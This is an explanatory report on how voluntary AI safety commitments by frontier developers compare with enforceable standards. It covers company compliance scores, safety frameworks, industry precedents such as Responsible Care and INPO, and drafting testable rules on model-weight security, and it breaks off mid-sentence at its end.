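# Turning voluntary AI safety commitments into enforceable standards and public reporting

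## What AI companies have promised and what a standard is

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that AI companies make, without being legally required to, about how they will build, test and release their models. Since 2023, most large developers have signed up to several sets of them, usually at government-hosted events. Some promises state broad values, while others are fairly specific, such as letting outsiders attack a model before release to see what harm it can do. A company that breaks a promise usually faces little beyond criticism. Governments, researchers and standards bodies have therefore looked for ways to give the promises more force, mainly by turning them into testable requirements, putting those requirements into standards and laws, and having companies report publicly on whether they comply.

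The companies that matter most here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and a handful of others. Laws define "frontier developer" more narrowly, often by the amount of computing power used in training.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, among them Cohere, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies promised to:

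- test models by having their own staff and outsiders play the attacker, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to biological and cyber misuse;
- share information about dangers with governments and with each other;
- guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against thieves and insiders;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks;
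- report publicly what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suited for;
- give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy;
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Some of the commitments are much more specific than others. Anyone can check whether a company's image generator adds a watermark, but it is hard to imagine conduct that would break the promise to help with great challenges. The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and none of the commitments had a deadline. The companies said they would keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so both sides understood the promises as temporary.

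The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, covered fewer topics in more depth. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later.

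Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer names the severe risks it tests for and sets thresholds, which are levels of risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. A threshold might be the point at which a model gives a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon. The developer then describes the safeguards it will use to stay below each threshold and what it will do if a model reaches one. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep its risk below the threshold.

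That is the strongest promise in any of the sets, but its strength depends almost entirely on where the threshold is. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments and other trusted parties "as appropriate". A company can therefore technically keep its promise by choosing a threshold that its models will not reach for years, or by moving the threshold when a model gets close. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the public benefit.

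### Paris and Dumfries House

Two further sets of commitments came at the end of 2026. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, and a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), builds explicitly on the Seoul commitments. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to set up mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. The White House list had nothing on shutdown. Signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. Governments commit to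 offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The signatories make two commitments on outside testing, one weaker than the other. All signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, with independent third-party evaluation. Where a country's authorities have not set or recognised any safety standards for frontier models, there is nothing to comply with. In a separate passage, developers commit to supporting independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only as far as this fits existing practices and arrangements. A developer could defend almost any level of access under that wording. On serious incidents, the signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. In the detailed text, however, they only recognise the value of strengthening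 existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Official sources differ slightly on who signed and on the text. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also lists four civil society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch list from the following day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine states and nine companies. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra states but not the missing company. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris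 Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian copy does not.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. It also notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Each company still chooses its own, as under the Seoul commitments.

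The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are looser still. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles III and AI executives at a Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed the text in confidential talks. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) describes all ten principles. They present AI as an essential engine of progress and caution at the frontier as common sense. Under the principles, AI must serve people and the environment, those with power over it must answer for its use, and humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, in both the physical and digital worlds. AI should also be safe, honest and transparent by design, its benefits and burdens should be fairly shared, and it should widen access to education and good work.

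A more direct passage in the principles states that absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems will need international agreement, and that anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards should have to answer for it. But the principles contain no procedure for doing either. The Ditchley Foundation, which published them, explains in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) that they are meant to frame values and limits for judging future choices, and expressly not to prescribe a regulatory system. Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other technology companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026), which relays British press reports, the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but none has formally signed.

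The table covers ten of the best-known developers. For Dumfries House, it shows only whether the Ditchley Foundation named each developer as a participant.

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No | Took part |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Cohere | Joined September 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not named |
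| Google | Signed | Signed | No | Took part |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Joined September 2023 | Joined later | No | Took part |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| xAI | No | Signed | No | Not named |

### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments have real advantages, most obviously speed, although some critics dismiss them as public relations. The White House commitments came four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and legislators had to work out rules for general-purpose models along the way because the original 2021 proposal didn't cover them.

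Promises are also easier to revise than laws, which is useful because nobody in 2023 knew which tests would turn out to be informative. A company can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, while amending a statute may take years. Promises can also cover companies that no single legislature could regulate. The Seoul signatories were based in six countries, including China and the United States.

Finally, governments can see how a rule works in practice before they make it law. Only a few developers had anything like a safety framework before the Seoul summit. Once more companies had published one, legislators in California and the drafters of the EU's code of practice had real examples, including bad ones, to work from.

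Critics usually object to the lack of follow-up more than to the content. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the Paris text, but that it would never work without regulators to pursue it, because earlier promises had not worked either. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also raises a doubt about coverage, because the governments of the two leading AI nations did not join. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who welcomed the Dumfries House Principles, told the BBC that recent cyberattacks show companies cannot keep deciding alone what happens.

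These objections don't do much to weaken the argument from speed, which is a good reason to begin with promises but not to stop there. They do weaken the argument from flexibility. A company that can tighten its framework in weeks can loosen it just as fast, and it will be most tempted to do so when a rival is about to release a better model. Some governments seem to see promises as a first step. Freedom Bunker reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. An accord at the White House in September 2026 instead moved towards standards that the industry runs under government supervision.

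### Promises, standards, codes and laws

A standard is a document, agreed through a set procedure, with requirements or guidance for judging a product, a process or an organisation. For example, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the size of A4 paper at 210 by 297 millimetres. Anyone with a ruler can check whether a sheet conforms, and printer makers and paper mills can rely on that size without speaking to each other. ISO is a standards body, an organisation that writes and maintains standards. Others include national institutes, as well as CEN and CENELEC, which work together on European standards for AI.

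A promise differs from a standard in who controls the wording. A company writes its own promise, or negotiates it with a government over a few weeks, and can reinterpret it later. A company is only one of many participants in drafting a standard, and it cannot change the text by itself afterwards. But the law does not normally require anyone to use a standard, such as the A4 paper size.

A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, and the state can punish breaches. Legislators often write laws in general terms, requiring for example that a product be "safe", and leave the technical detail to standards. A code of practice can also provide this detail. Under the EU's AI Act, developers may voluntarily follow a code to show that they meet the Act's binding duties for general-purpose models. The word "voluntary" therefore covers very different situations. A company can ignore the Dumfries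 House Principles without having to explain itself to anyone, but one that declines to follow the EU code must still show some other way of meeting the law.

Somebody also has to check whether a company meets the requirements. This is called conformity assessment, and its value depends a good deal on who does it. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the company reports on itself. This costs little, and the company knows its own systems best, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. In a second-party assessment, a customer does the checking. For example, a bank that plans to use an AI model might send its own specialists to examine the developer's security. The bank has every reason to be strict, but its specialists look at what matters to the bank, and the public may never see the result. In a third-party assessment, the checking is done by an independent party, such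 as a certification firm or a government testing institute. It has no stake in the sale, but it needs access that only the developer can give.

### From promise to sanction

Turning a promise into something enforceable takes several steps, and the Paris Call's clause on outside testing can illustrate each one. Their order can vary. The EU, for instance, passed its AI Act first and is still waiting for many of the standards meant to support it.

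1. Promise: developers declare that they will support independent evaluation. Without a promise, critics have no public position to hold a company to.
2. Testable requirement: somebody settles what the promise left open, such as which models it covers, how many weeks of access evaluators get and what they may publish. Without this, a company and its critics can look at the same conduct and disagree forever about whether it kept the promise.
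3. Agreed standard: developers, customers, governments and researchers settle on a single version of the requirement through a standards body. Without one, each company writes its own version and nobody can compare the results. The Paris signatories want common technical standards but do not name any.
4. Legal weight: a statute, a government purchasing rule or a contract makes the standard count. Without it, careful companies bear the cost of testing while competitors simply stay out, as Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call.
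5. Public report: the company publishes how it meets each requirement. Without a report, customers, journalists and rival companies cannot tell who complies. The safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised to publish cover part of this, though a framework describes what a company plans to do and not whether it did it.
6. Outside check: someone independent examines the evidence behind the report. Without that check, readers have only the company's word about itself.
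7. Sanction: a breach leads to a fine, a court order or the loss of a market. Without a sanction, a company can decide that breaking the rule is worth the bad press, and none of the four sets of promises provides for one.

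## How well companies keep voluntary promises

Even without penalties, a promise can change what a company does if the company meant it or fears the embarrassment of breaking it. Outsiders have now had time to check whether companies kept the White House and Seoul commitments. The largest developers have done much of what they promised, at least on paper, while many smaller signatories have done little that outsiders can see. The record is worst on the most demanding promise, to stop work on a model when no safeguard makes it safe enough.

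### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on the 2023 commitments. The White House never defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so the team split the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. For example, the three indicators for the commitment on model weights are whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it. The other commitments have between two and seven indicators each.

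The team then looked for evidence on all 16 signatories, which meant 480 separate scores. They accepted only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, model documentation, policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement, which was high for yes/no questions, to the vague wording of the commitments.

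OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%) were close behind, and Apple came last with 13%. The average was just above half. The final version of the paper, in the proceedings of the AIES 2025 conference, gives it as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results, and other versions have 52% or 53%. The scores vary far more between commitments than these averages suggest:

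| White House commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Model-weight security | 17% |

Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored zero on model-weight security. The average for this commitment must be the 17% given in the paper's abstract, not the 22.9% in its results section. The paper also reports that no company got full marks, so the other five could not have raised the average above 21%. Giving Palantir all three points instead of none produces the higher figure.

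The 92% score for watermarking overstates how well companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and could get points for having nothing to watermark. The eight that made such models averaged 84%, which was still the best result on any commitment. Partial credit for information sharing was also easy to get. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. They were also the only companies that had red-teamed their models for every type of risk named in the red-teaming commitment.

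Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74% on average, against 41% for the rest. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the early signatories' normal practices. If so, the promises partly described what those companies were already doing. The study cannot show whether this explains the gap or whether the early signatories took their promises more seriously, because it scores each company only once and does not compare them with similar companies that promised nothing.

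### When silence counts as failure

The study's main limitation is that it gives companies no credit for anything they keep to themselves. A developer with excellent security scores zero if it publishes nothing about it on its website. It may have a good reason to say little, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Companies also promised the public information about what they did in only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting.

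Wang and colleagues accept all this, but reply that it is fair to judge the companies on public evidence because they publicised their promises widely and had spoken in favour of transparency. They also point out that at least one company met each weight-security indicator on published documents alone, which suggests that the others could reveal more without putting their weights at risk. This is a good answer if the purpose of the commitments was to earn public trust, as the White House said it was. The scores still do not measure conduct, because a zero for weight security means that readers have no evidence, and the weights may still be safe.

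The scores can also be too generous. OpenAI got both points for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. But a year after the first commitments, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta's programmes left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI may have widened its programme by the time Wang and colleagues scored it. Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that companies were technically keeping most of the promises, often in a weak form, because the wording was so loose that even a programme with large gaps arguably complied.

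Companies' own accounts do not settle whether they kept their promises. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues rejected this because they counted only sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting security flaws but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. The team gave Meta a point on protecting children for working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Because the promises are so broad, a company can get full credit for doing something useful on a subject even if it also does something harmful.

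### Who published a safety framework

The central Seoul promise is easier to check, because a company has either published a safety framework or not. Twenty companies had signed by early 2025, including four that joined late. By December 2025, twelve of them had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The twelve were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

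That left eight signatories without a framework: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, did not count either as a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that the failure was not specifically Chinese. The other five companies were from elsewhere. In June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still listed Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as having no framework.

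Several of the twelve published their frameworks only around the deadline. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the frameworks date from 2025, the year of the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit that February and did not finish it until August. Nvidia published its framework after xAI's draft came out, since METR's list at one point included the draft but still showed Nvidia's framework as missing. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter standard. Its press release, published by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), concluded that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise.

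The Seoul signatories promised to include thresholds and halting conditions in the documents they published. METR found thresholds based on a model's abilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere had none. So in December 2025, fewer than a third of the Seoul signatories had a framework that covered the main things they had promised to include.

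### What the outside ratings add

A framework can cover all the expected topics and still commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

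This is a demanding standard for a young industry, as the researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. A good part of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not doing what one of their competitors already does. For instance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a practice other industries have used for decades.

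Stelling and colleagues also found that much of the wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Several measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. If every company does this, the acceptable level of risk can rise for all of them without any company breaking a rule.

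The index published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers much more than safety frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic kept the C+ it had received in the winter of 2025, Google DeepMind stayed at C, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Meta rose from D to D+, while xAI fell from D to F. No company received a good overall grade in either of the last two editions. The best grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B-.

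The table lists these grades beside the scores Wang and colleagues gave companies on the White House commitments. It covers eleven companies that signed at least one of the two sets.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Safety framework | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 | Overall index grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | B- | C+ |
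| Google | 77% | Published | C | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | Published | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | Published | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Published | C- | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | Published | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | Published | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | None | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None | F | F |

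The index grades warrant some caution. The reviewers weigh the indicators as they see fit, so nobody can recompute a grade from the evidence. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. Two indicators also reward companies for cooperating with the institute's own projects, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised.

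Mistral, which did not answer the survey, objected for another reason. It told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its way of developing models (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, AFP report carried by NDTV). Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit, because a developer can hardly monitor a model that runs on other people's computers. But an open developer can still publish a safety framework, as Meta did in February 2025, when its leading models were also open.

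### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Two cases show more clearly than the ratings how a company can fail to keep a promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days. It did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In the White House commitments, Google had promised to report on significant new models, and in Seoul it had promised to be open about its safety work.

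Google said it had not yet published the card because the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it contained too little about the tests for dangerous abilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

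Google had a point under its own distinction between experimental and general releases, since the card came out two months before the model became generally available in June. But people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it, whatever the developer calls the release. Neither set of commitments defined a release or set a deadline for publishing a report, so critics could show that Google had been slow but not that it had broken its commitments.

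### Anthropic's pause commitment

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, from February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it expressly does not commit to following alone.

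*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces Anthropic's reasons for revising its commitments. The company wanted commitments that would be difficult but "still achievable in the current environment", while continuing to describe the risks that the industry has to deal with collectively. It still promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic announced most of these changes, but its announcement did not specifically mention that it had also removed a commitment on deleting model weights.

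The case for the change is serious. If the most careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may build systems with the same dangerous abilities a little later, and the developer that stopped will have less money and influence to do anything about it. Withdrawing a promise in advance is also more honest than breaking it when it comes due.

The old promise mattered most when competitors were close behind, because a company with a comfortable lead can wait a few months anyway. Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. One of the institute's reviewers thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, mainly because it was the most detailed. A reader who looked only at the grades would not learn that the company had just given up its most demanding commitment.

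The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. OpenAI, for example, can now adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. The leading companies say they would support a pause if several developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. They have not specified what would trigger or end such a pause, or who would decide.

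### Why careful companies lose out

Companies ask for these conditions because of free-riding, or enjoying the benefits of a common effort without contributing to it. Suppose ten developers could each delay a release by a month for extra testing. Each delay costs the developer that makes it $100 million in lost sales, but saves all ten developers $50 million each in expected losses, because a disaster at one company would bring lawsuits, public anger and harsh new rules for all of them.

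If all ten delay, each saves $500 million and pays $100 million, which leaves it $400 million ahead. But a developer that skips the delay while the other nine go through with it saves $450 million and pays nothing. Skipping leaves a developer $50 million better off however many of the others delay. If all ten skip for this reason, nobody gains anything. A public promise solves the problem only if breaking it costs a company more than $50 million, and a few days of bad press may cost much less than that.

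This example simplifies real companies. Some leaders care about safety for its own sake, and a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff. Still, the example explains why companies have kept promises to publish documents better than promises to pause. Publishing a framework costs little and earns some goodwill, while a company that pauses loses sales to competitors.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

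The chemical industry faced a similar problem after December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. Members assessed their own progress. In the early years the association did not require outside inspections and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

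In a 2000 paper in the Academy of Management Journal, Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety programme. They compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories have to report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation without sanctions is vulnerable to companies that join for the reputation and do little of the work.

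Later research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found in 2013 that the programme had failed to reduce pollution, but in separate work they found that participating plants had fewer accidents. Free-riding may explain the difference. A company has good reason to prevent accidents, which injure its own workers and stop its production, but less reason to cut pollution, because much of the harm falls on other people.

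The chemical association could point to falling emissions at its members' plants, but emissions were falling elsewhere too. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to publish the same kind of figures. AI developers face no similar requirement and mostly choose for themselves what to measure and publish. The chemical association later required its members to be certified by outside auditors.

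### The nuclear operators' institute

Experts usually judge the American nuclear industry's scheme a success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and before the end of the year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Over the following decade, unplanned emergency shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation fell sharply. Nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed, because government regulation became stricter over the same period and there were no non-members to compare with. But the political scientist Joseph Rees gave INPO much of the credit in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

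INPO inspects its members, which Responsible Care did not do at first. Teams that include experienced staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade what they see. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives. An executive would probably find it much harder to mislead people who run similar plants about the state of a plant than to mislead the public.

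Poor performance also costs operators money. Their mutual insurance company requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires all reactor operators to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to press its peers to be safer.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO's peer pressure. Its importance became clear at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, and senior executives left.

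AI developers have at most a rough version of peer inspection. Some let outsiders test their models, but usually by invitation. The Future of Life Institute found that almost none had a truly independent review of their safety tests. AI developers also compete much harder than the nuclear operators did. Most American power companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies with regulated prices, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor safely. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell to the same customers, so they have good commercial reasons to keep their methods from each other.

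INPO keeps its reports on nuclear plants confidential, which encourages staff to be frank with inspectors. The public could accept this because a regulator with its own inspectors was watching the same plants. Copying this confidentiality for AI developers without such a regulator would be risky, because outsiders would still have to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish.

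## Rewriting a promise as a requirement that can be tested

Google's critics could not prove that the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a promise, because nobody had defined "release" or set a deadline. Careful drafting can fix omissions like these, and standards writers have settled conventions for it. Drafting helps less when a requirement concerns something nobody knows how to measure, which still includes many of the dangers of AI models.

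### The parts of a requirement

A testable requirement must specify who has the duty, what they must do or achieve, how much is enough, when the duty applies and what evidence would show that they met it. Under a typical food-safety rule, for example, a restaurant must keep cooked food at 63°C or above until serving it, and record the temperature every two hours. The restaurant has the duty, hot food is the outcome, 63°C is the threshold, the duty begins when cooking ends, and the written temperatures are the evidence. An inspector can check the food with a thermometer, and a cook who disagrees can repeat the measurement with another. If the rule required only "suitably hot" food, they could not settle a disagreement by measuring. Without the written record, the inspector would know only about the day of the visit.

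The verb also determines whether a sentence in a standard is a requirement. The 2021 edition of the drafting rules shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, allows only a fixed set of verb forms: "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), who work on occupational safety standards in Germany, explain that "shall" permits no deviation, while "should" only recommends one option among several. A company can therefore ignore every "should" in a standard and still truthfully claim to follow it. Miesner and Mattiuzzo advise committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it isn't, to consider leaving the passage out, because a court may later expect a company to have known and followed the recommendation anyway.

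Even in a voluntary standard, the word "shall" sets a requirement, and a company that claims to comply without meeting it is making a false claim. In 2025 Google DeepMind's safety framework matched levels of dangerous ability to levels of security, but it called the security levels recommendations, so the company could have fallen short of them without breaching the framework.

### Why the promise on model weights is so hard to break

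In 2023 companies promised to protect the weights of their unreleased models. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and that producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with such a model costs less than half a cent.

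The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits companies to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". A company that spends any money on security has invested in it. The explanation under the heading is only slightly more specific. It requires a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats and an "appropriately secure" environment for storing and using the model weights. The only standard for the insider threat programme is the protection the company gives its other most valuable secrets, so a company that protects all its secrets badly can still meet it. The promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it comes closest to being testable, but the company also decides what their jobs require.

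The scope is just as loose. Wang and colleagues point out that the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any on the market, while the text for companies that joined in September covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July wording, a company that trailed its rivals might never have had a model to protect. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise about weights means little for them under either wording.

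Even the theft of a model's weights would not prove that a company had broken its promise, because it promised only to invest in safeguards. Wang and colleagues wrote three yes/no questions on weight security, on which companies averaged 17%, but the questions set no minimum level of security. A company with a locked server room and one with a guarded, windowless bunker could both get the point for a secure environment.

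### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report on securing model weights provides the missing scale by defining five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. With the experts' help, they estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They assigned most security measures to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method the measure defends against. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

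| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant software for using the weights, two independent layers of security |
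| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

The White House promise covers insider threats, which RAND does not include among the threats SL2 is meant to stop, so SL3 is the lowest level that fits the promise the companies signed. RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

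The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most. A committee could therefore write detailed rules for the lower levels with some confidence, but equally detailed rules for SL4 or SL5 would commit the standard to one side of an unresolved dispute.

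### Rewriting the promise in stages

Suppose a committee begins by settling who has the duty and which models it covers:

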